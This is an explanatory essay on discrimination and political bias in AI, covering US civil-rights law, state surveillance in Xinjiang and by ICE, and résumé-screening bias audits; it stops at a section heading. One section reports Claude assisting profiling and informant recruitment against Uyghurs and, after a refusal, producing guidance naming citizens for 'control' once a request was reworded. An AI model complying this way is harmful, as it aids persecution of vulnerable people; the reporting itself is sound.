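# Discrimination and Political Bias in Deployed AI Systems

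## The two worries and the concepts behind them

Discrimination in an AI system means treating people worse because of their race, sex, religion or a similar trait, or producing worse results for them as a group. Political bias means favouring the opinions of one political side. Both matter more as organisations hand work over to AI. Automated systems now screen job applications, rate borrowers, help landlords choose tenants and flag people for suspected benefits fraud, as the civil rights lawyer Chiraag Bains describes in *When Machines Discriminate* (2026). Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text, also answer the public's questions on subjects from tax forms to abortion. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models, and more than a billion people use AI.

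People have two nearly opposite fears about AI. Civil rights groups and advocates for minorities fear that AI will discriminate against particular populations, or help governments persecute them. US officials, conservative critics and some technology executives fear that AI will impose contested social norms, which they usually call "liberal" or "woke", on everyone who uses it.

### Discrimination and persecution

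The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 American organisations, wrote in its *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026) that decision-making AI systems "frequently exhibit systemic biases against marginalized communities". Its examples were systems that advised landlords to exclude qualified Black and Latino renters, and systems that wrongly ended the benefits of people with disabilities. Damon Hewitt, head of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, traces the harm to data that "reflects generations of systemic injustice".

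Part of the complaint is that people rejected by an algorithm have no one to argue with. In TheGrio's *Democrats introduce AI Civil Rights Act to protect Black Americans and others* (2025), one of the Democrats who presented the act in December 2025 describes a hypothetical woman with steady work who applies for housing and "got denied by an algorithm," with no reason given and no landlord to question.

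Persecution is a different matter, because it needs no mistake. In its *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), a comment to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, the US consumer-protection agency), the Lawyers' Committee objects to facial recognition, licence-plate readers and tools that search social media for "individuals whose ideology the government opposes". A hiring tool that misjudges people does harm by being wrong. A tool that finds dissidents does more harm the better it works, so a test of its accuracy would miss the point of the objection. (Errors matter here too: the Lawyers' Committee notes that facial recognition is less accurate for Black and Asian people and for women, which puts them at greater risk of being mistaken for someone else.)

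### "Woke" AI

The US government supports the opposite fear. When President Trump signed an order in July 2025 on which models federal agencies may buy, he said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

"Woke" is a loose and mostly hostile word for left-wing attitudes to race, sex and gender. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) comes closest to an official definition, under the name "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). The White House counts as DEI the suppression or distortion of facts about race or sex, the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's output, discrimination by race or sex, and the incorporation of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Anyone can check some of these complaints against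 the facts, for example whether a picture of a medieval pope is historically plausible. But whether a model is wrong to bring up unconscious bias in an answer about hiring depends on what one thinks of the idea.

One of the White House's own examples of political bias is a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but agreed when the request named other races. That is a complaint about discrimination in the ordinary sense, so the two worries have more in common than their slogans suggest.

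David Sacks, speaking in November 2025 as the White House's AI and cryptocurrency czar, thought the term "woke AI" was too mild. He preferred "Orwellian AI", meaning AI that "rewrites history in real time to serve a current political agenda", as DeSoto reports in *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson speaks of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" in a Federal Trade Commission (2026) announcement. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, has used the worry to promote itself. A spokesperson described every other major model as "lobotomised by the woke mind virus", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'*.

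Each camp tends to deny that the other's problem exists. The Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology (2025) replied to Trump's order that "there is no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works. That division leaves out some political bias. A chatbot could write a rich essay for one party's voters and a grudging one for the other's without wronging any group protected by the main federal civil rights laws, which don't cover political opinion. The Justice Department (2026) writes of "so-called 'algorithmic discrimination'", which is hard to reconcile with the cases that Bains collects.

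### Two meanings of "liberal"

In American politics, "liberal" means left of centre, roughly the Democratic Party's side. Miller uses it this way in his Fox News article *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (2026) when he writes of "liberal bias" in chatbots. Political philosophers use the word for an older and broader tradition of individual rights against the state and the majority, and of tolerance for beliefs and ways of life one dislikes. Many American conservatives are liberals in this broader sense.

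The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues from the wider tradition in its *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026). It says government may not regulate private speech to balance public debate, even when the aim is to let every voice be heard, because officials would use that power to promote their own ideologies and suppress the alternatives. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises a related concern in a *Public Comment* (2026) by Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño, who ask what happens to expression and innovation when federal regulators decide which models count as "accurate".

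The distinction changes what a charge of liberal bias means. A chatbot that argues for a wealth tax leans left. One that tells a user in a country with blasphemy laws that people should be free to leave their religion takes no side between Democrats and Republicans, but it does press a contested norm on someone who may resent it. A developer could remove all party preference from a chatbot and leave that norm in place. The demand for an even-handed chatbot, including the White House's version, also draws on the wider liberal tradition, since it rests on the idea that people with opposed opinions deserve the same service.

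### Few developers, many users

What the worries share is alarm at concentration. A prejudiced landlord turns away the tenants who come to him, and a partisan teacher reaches one classroom. A handful of developers set how the leading models behave, so one decision about training recurs in every conversation. Tools that judge people spread in a similar way. Workday and its competitors supply applicant-tracking systems to thousands of companies, including over 98% of the Fortune 500, and Bains warns that such systems can repeat past discrimination "at unprecedented scale and speed". (The 98% is a measure of reach and not of harm, and not every employer switches on the AI features that score and rank applicants.)

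A developer can set a language model's behaviour at four points. The White House budget director, Russell Vought, lists them in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo on what federal agencies may ask sellers to disclose.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next fragment of a very large collection of text from what came before, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the right fragment more likely. It learns whatever patterns make prediction easier, and some of those are stereotypes, even though nobody tells it what to think of women or Republicans. Bains cites research on vast bodies of internet text in which "computer programmer" is more closely associated with "man", and "homemaker" with "woman". Developers choose the text and the proportions of each kind, but there is too much for anyone to read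 it all.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They show the model good answers to copy, then have people or other models rate its attempts. They often use those ratings to train a reward model, which predicts the score a new answer would get, and then train the main model to produce answers that score well. Written rules guide the process. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec, which the ACLU cites, directs ChatGPT to answer factual questions from reliable sources and not to contribute to extremist agendas that promote violence. Someone has to decide which sources are reliable and which agendas are extremist. If raters consistently reward cautious answers about immigration over blunt ones, the model may also learn to be cautious on subjects they never rated.

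The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. The model reads it as text, so the developer can change it in minutes without retraining the model. In February 2025 users noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. They could see it only because xAI makes its prompts public. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI engineer blamed an employee for the change and said the company had reversed it as soon as people pointed it out.

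Filters sit outside the chatbot's model. A moderation classifier, for example, is a separate model that scores the user's message or the draft answer for a category such as hate speech. The system blocks the text if the score passes a threshold, and the user may well mistake the block for the chatbot's own opinion. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless messages that the filter wrongly flags.

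Vought notes that firms that resell a model can add their own prompts, filters and further training. The same model may therefore behave differently in a bank's app than in the developer's own app, so a slanted answer alone is not enough to establish who caused the slant or whether anyone intended it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Intent matters a great deal in American discrimination law, which recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule produces worse outcomes for one protected group.

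The leading case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). At a North Carolina power plant, the company required applicants for any job above the lowest tier to have a high school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. These requirements shut out Black applicants at much higher rates than white ones and had no relation to job performance. The Supreme Court unanimously held them unlawful, regardless of the company's motives.

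Later rulings turned this into a three-step test, which Bains sets out. The person suing must first show a statistically significant gap between the people the employer selected and the qualified people available. The employer can then defend the requirement by showing that it relates to the job. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying another method that would serve the employer equally well and produce a smaller gap.

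Whether a discrimination case about software survives can depend on which concept it relies on. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed his disparate treatment claim because he had shown too little sign of intent, but let his disparate impact claims proceed. The judge did not rule on whether the software discriminates.

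As for how large a gap has to be, US agencies use a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), they generally take it as evidence of adverse impact when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Suppose that a screening tool selects 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 35 of 100 from another. The rates are 0.50 and 0.35, and

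0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7,

which is below 0.8. The tool fails. It would have passed had it selected 40 from the second group.

The four-fifths rule doesn't account for sample size, so courts also consider statistical significance, typically at the 5% level. If the tool treated the groups alike, chance would produce a gap as large as 50 against 35 only about 3% of the time, so this example fails both tests. With 10 of 20 against 7 of 20, the ratio is still 0.7, but chance could easily explain the gap. With 5,000 of 10,000 against 4,500 of 10,000, the ratio is 0.9, but chance is no longer a serious explanation. Screening software handles numbers of that size, so it can pass the four-fifths rule and still show a disparity that is almost certainly real.

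### Where the worries collide

Suppose the employer in the example has 85 places and wants to pass the test. Moving three places from the first group to the second is enough, because selecting 47 people from the first and 38 from the second gives a ratio of 0.81. How the software picks those three is then what matters.

The crude fix is to give the second group a lower pass mark. Three people from the first group then lose their places because of their group, which is disparate treatment by definition. Deleting race from the data does not solve the problem either, because other facts act as proxies for it. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, for example, a ZIP code is a strong predictor of race.

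A better way is to find and drop a requirement that doesn't help predict job performance, like Duke Power's diploma. Three people may still lose out, but only because they owed their lead to something irrelevant. Alternatively, the developer can build several models that predict equally well and keep the one with the smallest gap. Bains cites legal research holding that such alternatives almost always exist. Either way, the finished software applies one rule to everybody and doesn't need data on anyone's race. But the developer has to sort people by group first to calculate the 0.7, spot the stand-in or compare the models.

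Bains, following the legal scholar Pauline Kim, regards most of this work as removing unfairness, not as "reverse discrimination". The Justice Department takes nearly the opposite view. In April 2026 it argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring AI companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact. Colorado's legislature has since voted to drop that requirement. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Sacks said that developers could comply with the requirement only by building "a new DEI layer" into their models, and that this meant "we're back to woke AI again."

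The FTC has proposed a related theory, that a company may be deceiving consumers if it alters its AI's output to comply with a law like Colorado's. The Lawyers' Committee objects that this leads to the bizarre conclusion that a company would be deceiving people if it tried to fix a tenant-screening tool that approves white applicants and rejects similarly situated Black ones. That case is easy because the tool is making mistakes. The hard case is a factor that predicts the outcome but is unevenly spread because of past discrimination, as credit scores may be. Removing such a factor to reduce the gap between groups can make the tool less accurate. The three-step test lets a company keep the factor if it has a good business reason and no equally useful alternative. This is much milder than the rule Sacks described to Fox Business in *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke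 ideology'*, under which any disparate impact is illegal.

The ACLU would keep the two disputes apart by separating speech from conduct. A chatbot's political writing is often speech, which the First Amendment protects, while choosing whom to hire is conduct, which the law may regulate. This distinction is clear enough for a tenant-screening score but harder to apply to a language model, because the same model can rank résumés for one customer and explain affirmative action to another. A developer who uses post-training to even out the rankings may also alter the explanations. Sacks has a point to that extent. But an employer can often correct the rankings in its own screening tool, by dropping a criterion or hiding a ZIP code, without changing anyone else's chatbot.

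## How governments use AI to single out populations

Systems that single people out usually follow the same sequence. An agency links records from separate offices, so that a phone, a car and a benefits claim are all tied to one person. Software identifies people by face, phone or number plate as they move around. A program flags or scores them, and an official decides how to act on the result. The person may or may not be able to contest the decision. Governments can use AI at any of these steps, but in the best-known case it seems to have done less than the authorities claimed.

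### Xinjiang's police platform

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China. Police there use a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), built by CETC, a state-owned military contractor. Human Rights Watch obtained a November 2017 version of the phone app that connects officers to the platform, and had a Berlin security firm reverse-engineer it. Human Rights Watch published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

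The national identity number links all the data about a person. Officers type in the person's height to the centimetre, blood type, car colour and political affiliation. More data comes from cameras, checkpoints, devices that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones, electricity records, and petrol stations, where drivers must swipe an identity card to fill up. Data like this accumulates quickly. In a recent example from Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief*, a tracking system had recorded one woman 78 times at a single intersection, and some of its data came from privately owned cameras on ski lifts.

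Identification happens largely at checkpoints. People know they are showing a card or their face, but not that some of the gates also read their phones' identifying codes. When the platform recognises someone of interest, it can instruct the officer to collect more information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

Much of the flagging appears to have relied on simple if-then rules. People were flagged for investigation if they drove a car registered to someone else, used more electricity than "normal", had a phone that dropped off the network, stayed abroad "too long" or had any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp. The app also told officers to look into people whose relatives had got a new phone number. On this evidence, the AI was mostly in the cameras, and the criteria were simple enough for a clerk to apply with a spreadsheet, given enough time. However, Human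 Rights Watch could not access the central system, so there may be more sophisticated statistics behind the rules.

Few of the rules mention religion (one that does bans preaching the Quran without permission), and the platform gathers data on everyone in the region, but a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture suggests that officials applied the rules selectively. If they had ignored ethnicity, they would have detained some people who weren't Uyghur. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) reports that everyone on the spreadsheet is Uyghur, although Uyghurs make up only 80% of the population in the area where it apparently originated.

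The spreadsheet lists a reason for each detention, usually in a sentence or two. One woman, "Ms. T", was detained for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister. One man was detained for having studied the Quran in the mid-1980s. Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about 10% of the detainees but accused no one in that group of violence. About four in five of the group were detained because of something a relative had done.

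Officials were supposed to check each flag before anyone acted on it. A confidential bulletin from June 2017, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14*, gives the results for one week. The platform named 24,412 people in four southern prefectures as suspicious (the prefecture totals add up to 24,612). Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the camps, and put 706 in criminal detention, so about two in three were detained. Officials could not yet detain another 5,508. The committee did not want such cases dropped, and called people who were difficult to check "risks within risks".

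The officers who reviewed the platform's results had arrest quotas, which weakened human review, a common safeguard for automated decisions. An official who helped run the platform told Human Rights Watch that after the quotas were introduced, officers detained drunks and people who argued with their neighbours, and accused them of extremism. Later, worn out by the number of checks, officers would clear people by asking leading questions and filling in the form. Some people seem to have been detained or spared more because of the state of the paperwork than because of the platform's data about them.

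Contesting a flag was nearly impossible. Detainees had no lawyer and no trial, and there was no formal way to find out what information the platform held about a person. A man Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm at a shopping mall a week after police released him. The police advised him to stay away from public places and explained that "they update the list every day".

### What the state has bought since

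Those leaks and interviews mostly describe the years 2016 to 2018. More recent evidence comes from government and company procurement records. In *Monitoring the Frontier*, a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) traced the suppliers of surveillance technology in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The study drew on a collection of more than 300,000 of these records, according to Tatlow and Feng (2026) in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*.

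Introvigne (2026), in *The Paper Trail of Repression*, describes how C4ADS searched procurement records for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data". C4ADS flagged records that contained at least two of the terms, because a single term can easily appear in an innocent order. It flagged 368 contracts in Xinjiang, and the police were the buyer in 55 of them.

Kondi concludes that all four regions share the same architecture of surveillance and control. Purchase records are good evidence of what the state owns, since the state wrote them, but weaker evidence of what it does. A contract doesn't show whom a camera picked out, and C4ADS acknowledges that agencies may never publish their most sensitive contracts. Testimony fills some of the gap. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) summarises a UN expert's report that describes Tibet as "a giant prison"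 under constant digital monitoring.

An earlier study by C4ADS (2026) gives more direct evidence of how agencies use the equipment. It found government records from Xinjiang in which the triggers for surveillance included indications of ethnic identity, whereas the rules in the 2017 app were mostly neutral. It also found a 2024 contract for a vocational school that specified American processors, graphics cards and face recognition hardware to track students' movements, meals and curfews in real time. The chips were too weak to fall under US export controls on AI chips, so controls aimed at the most advanced hardware will not prevent this kind of surveillance.

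It is unclear how much officials use AI to enforce the ethnic unity law that China passed in 2026. They could use existing systems to detect whatever the law forbids, but purchase records alone can't show which law a buyer intended to enforce.

The Chinese government defends its surveillance in Xinjiang as necessary against separatism, terrorism and extremism. Violence there has included the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital, and the government claimed in 2019 to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in five years. When journalists published the bulletin and other leaked documents that year, officials responded with a statement that appears in Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019). They said the centres offered vocational training, trainees could go home regularly, no orders for "detention camps" existed and Xinjiang was now "much safer". Experts consulted by the International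 Consortium of Investigative Journalists judged the documents genuine.

Violence in Xinjiang may well have fallen, but that would not support the official claim that the technology targets criminals "with precision". A government can prevent attacks by locking up enough people, even if it cannot tell attackers from anyone else. Ms. T's calls from her sister are evidence against the claim of precision.

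### Language models as analysts

Software built on if-then rules can count phone calls, but it can't interpret a sermon or follow an argument in a group chat. Security services used to need analysts for that, often ones who spoke rare languages. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company banned accounts that were linked to several governments and had used its Claude models for this work.

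One user, working in Chinese, gave Claude messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels to profile Uyghurs in Syria. The user looked for people who had money troubles, or who had relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could use as leverage. Claude then helped recruit informants by drafting messages in Syrian dialect and translating replies as they came in for the user, who knew no Arabic. Some of the targets belonged to Uyghur armed units in the new Syrian army, which are a conventional target for intelligence services. Others were journalists in the diaspora. Anthropic suspects, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

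Another group of accounts compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The dossier template included a field for each target's exploitable weaknesses. Anthropic believes that a single office with an AI assistant was producing thousands of investigations a month, work once done by many teams of analysts. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

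Claude refused some of these requests, but inconsistently. It declined to help with covert interrogation in the Syrian operation but assisted at every stage of the recruitment. A student at a Chinese police academy asked it for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but when the student reworded the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". In another case, it complied across many sessions without objecting.

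OpenAI has disclosed similar cases. In October 2025 it described a user who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a tool that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when Uyghurs travelled. The September 2026 issue of Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* describes another disclosure, about a person associated with Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents and foreign political figures.

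Account bans have limited reach because developers can see only what passes through their own services. A security bureau that loses its Claude account can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. The best of these models come from Chinese labs, which already build state censorship into their chatbots and are unlikely to refuse to serve the police.

### Immigration enforcement in the United States

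US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), combines records and scans faces to find people who may be in the country unlawfully. Unlawful presence is a legal status, not an ethnicity or a belief, and enforcing immigration law is a normal government job. But the databases cover far more people than ICE is looking for.

ICE uses a tool called ELITE, from the data company Palantir, to work out where people live. *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026) reports, citing the news site 404 Media, that the tool combines other government data with records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It maps potential targets, compiles a dossier on each and gives the person's current address a "confidence score". The score is a guess about the address,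 not a judgement of the person as in Xinjiang.

An agreement with the Medicaid authorities would give ICE the personal data of nearly 80 million patients. KFF, a health policy research group, doubts that anyone could pick out the immigrants who are in the country unlawfully. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, has asked a federal judge to block this use of the data because patients never consented to it. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has justified the company's government work by citing serious crime and national security. Experts warn that immigrant families will avoid seeking treatment, so the agreement may also harm people ICE never looks for.

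US immigration agents identify people on the street with an app called Mobile Fortify. The agent photographs someone's face, and the app sends the photo to a service that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses to check travellers. If nothing matches, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search those too. A match can bring up the person's name, nationality and any deportation order, according to *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a guide by the advocacy group Just Futures Law. People have no chance to decline, according to an internal Department of Homeland Security (DHS) document summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). DHS keeps the photos for 15 years, even those that match nobody. Agents had used the app 100,000 times by February 2026.

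During a raid in Oregon in 2025, agents scanned a detained woman's face with ICE's facial recognition app and got two different names, both wrong. 404 Media reported this in *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, citing a CBP official's testimony that it had obtained. ICE has told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status, which agents should trust over a birth certificate. The Oregon case shows that the app's results are not definitive, though one case does not establish an error rate.

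DHS has offered reporters little defence of the app, saying in October 2025 that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". Its internal documents give the purpose as verifying who someone is and, if warranted, their immigration status. There is a reasonable case for this, since a quick scan could clear a citizen who has left home without papers, and the app has reportedly identified someone as a US citizen. But that case depends on agents accepting a birth certificate as evidence when the app is wrong.

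Illinois and Chicago sued DHS over the app in January 2026, and nine Democratic senators had already urged ICE to stop using it. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported in June that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand other agencies access to a face-scanning app, mostly state and local police who help with immigration enforcement. It is unclear whether anyone could challenge a wrong match. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, found in Maine court records that ICE's data on people can feed into CBP's border screening, so an encounter with an agent may affect someone later.

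These lawsuits are also the clearest difference from Xinjiang. The public can read the Medicaid agreement because 404 Media and the Freedom of the Press Foundation sued DHS for it. This disclosure provides some check on the agency, but it does little to help a person being scanned with the phone.

### False matches in a huge gallery

Mobile Fortify draws on government databases that hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Size alone makes wrong matches likely. Face recognition software turns each photo into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. A score above some threshold counts as a match. Suppose that the software wrongly matches two different people only once in a million comparisons. A single search of all the images would then produce, on average,

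1,200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,200

false matches. To get down to one false match per thousand searches, the error rate would have to be about one in 1.2 trillion.

This assumes that the app compares the photo with every image, that every comparison carries the same risk and that the software reports everyone above the threshold. In practice, the app may search only part of the collection (200 million images would still give 200 false matches), and many of the images show the same people. A system may also display only the best match, which will usually be the right person if their photo is in the collection. The danger is greatest for people whose photo isn't there, because any match is then someone else. Raising the threshold removes false matches, but it also loses more of the correct ones, especially when the photo is dim or taken at an angle.

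Facial recognition produces more false matches for some groups than for others. The most widely cited figures come from a 2019 test of 189 algorithms by NIST, the US standards agency. When comparing two photos, many of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, and women more often than men. In searches of a large gallery, false match rates were especially high for Black women. If everyone in the gallery belonged to the same group, a tenfold rate would turn the 1,200 false matches into 12,000. The increase would be smaller in a real gallery, which includes a mix of people, because software mostly confuses people of the same sex, race and age.

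NIST found no detectable gap in false matches for a few of the most accurate search algorithms, so the gaps are not inevitable. One of these algorithms came from NEC, whose technology Mobile Fortify uses. That counts in the app's favour, but NIST ran the searches on police mugshots, which are well lit and taken from the front. The result may not hold for a photo of someone on a pavement. NIST still publishes results for individual algorithms, and they vary too much for a single figure to describe face recognition as a whole.

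### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

A government can also single out a group without meaning to harm it. The Dutch tax authority came under pressure to catch fraud after a 2013 scandal over gangs that claimed benefits for people from Bulgaria. It used a model to score the risk of applications for childcare benefit. The model was trained on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. Officials then reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores.

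The Dutch tax authority's risk model for childcare benefits used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an input. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that not having it raised the applicant's score, and that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of the score. The Dutch data protection authority ruled the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

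The model was only one part of the affair. The authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small errors, such as a missing signature, and for years the courts backed it. Tens of thousands of parents wrongly faced fraud accusations or ruinous repayment demands, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. In American legal terms, using nationality as an input is closer to disparate treatment than to disparate impact, even though the aim was to save money. Unlike Alim, the Dutch parents could appeal, but for a long time this did little to help most of them.

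### Can a developer refuse?

Anthropic could ban a Chinese police officer's account without asking anyone, but it has had more difficulty refusing the US government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. By February 2026 the Pentagon was threatening to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and it then did so.

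In August a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

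The Pentagon, like any military, has good reason not to depend on a supplier that might change or withdraw a product during an operation, and many people would rather have elected officials than a company decide what surveillance is acceptable. But Anthropic can retrain Claude to refuse requests like the police student's only because it can still influence its models after selling access to them. If a developer gave up that ability for every government customer, it could promise good behaviour only through the training the model already had, and the student got around Claude's training by asking twice.

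So a developer can refuse, if it can afford to. But Anthropic's condition covered only the mass surveillance of Americans, so it left out most of the world's population, and it doesn't bind other suppliers.

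## How models treat different groups when judging individuals

Some employers, lenders and hospitals now use a language model for the first assessment of applicants or patients. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen et al., 2026) repeats an estimate that about 90% of employers use AI tools to filter or rank candidates, but qualifies it with "allegedly". Most research on whether such models discriminate tests whether the same person would have got a different answer under another name.

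### The matched-pair test

To test a language model, a researcher takes one résumé and makes a copy that differs only in the name, the pronoun or the dialect. The model judges each version separately. If one group's versions do better across many pairs, the changed detail must be the cause. Economists first used this method on human employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés with distinctively White names got about 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with distinctively Black names.

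When the model answers yes or no, the gap is

gap = (share of White-named versions that get a yes) − (share of Black-named versions that get a yes).

Pairs in which both versions get the same answer cancel out. If there are n pairs, and the model accepts only the White-named version in b of them and only the Black-named version in c, then

gap = (b − c) / n, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 1.96 × √(b + c) / n.

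Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 pairs, with b = 40 and c = 20. The gap is 20/1,000, or 2 percentage points, and the margin of error is 1.96 × √60 / 1,000, or about 1.5 points. The true gap is probably between 0.5 and 3.5 points. With only 250 pairs and the same proportions, the margin would be about 3 points, and the researcher could not rule out a gap of zero. Real gaps are often about 2 points, so small studies can easily miss them or find them by luck.

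In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo 24,024 pairs of one White-named and one Black-named job candidate. The model accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, give or take 0.3.

The test can't detect harm from how the model treats work history, because both versions contain the same history. A model that marks down everyone with a career break would give "Emily" and "Ryan" the same answer, but it may reject more mothers. This would be disparate impact, and detecting it requires data on real applicants.

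### Newer models lean the other way, or not at all

Gao and colleagues ran the same test on 14 models, using about 6,000 real American job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only one that favoured White names, and it also favoured men, by 1.9 points. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of those nine results would no longer be significant under a stricter correction for testing many models. Most of the 13 also favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku did so the most, by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

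Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training first overcorrected for the bias in the pretraining text and then became more precise. That fits the OpenAI models, which went from favouring White names to favouring Black names to favouring neither. But the evidence for the stage before the overcorrection comes from a single model, and the researchers did not vary the training to test their explanation.

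Race and sex can also interact, so an average for all Black candidates can hide opposite effects for women and men. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 give scores out of 100 to about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names and work histories. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. These differences are tiny, but they can affect who gets hired because many candidates score near any cutoff. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to get the job than similar White men, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. The 2025 journal version found the same penalty for Black men in models such as GPT-4o, according to Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and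 Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*.

In the best evidence on recent large models, the gaps between groups are closer to zero. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

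Because a test that misses real gaps would also give a null result, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in some of the data to see if their method would recover them. It recovered large ones well but could not reliably distinguish the smallest from zero. They also used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision. Large gaps are therefore unlikely in these models under these prompts, but small ones remain possible.

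Two studies from November 2026 look beyond yes-or-no hiring decisions in the United States. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open-weight models on Indian résumés with surnames from groups that India's constitution protects because of caste or tribe, and found that the surnames had no overall effect. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five models, most of them older, to estimate salaries for 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés. In every combination of model and recruiter role, the estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions than for the female ones.

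Sex explains only part of that salary gap. The male versions also contained words such as "decisive", and the female versions contained words such as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues varied sex and wording separately on 300 résumés, the male-coded wording raised the estimate in every model they tested. The male name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only half of the cases, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

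### Gaps that appear with realistic details

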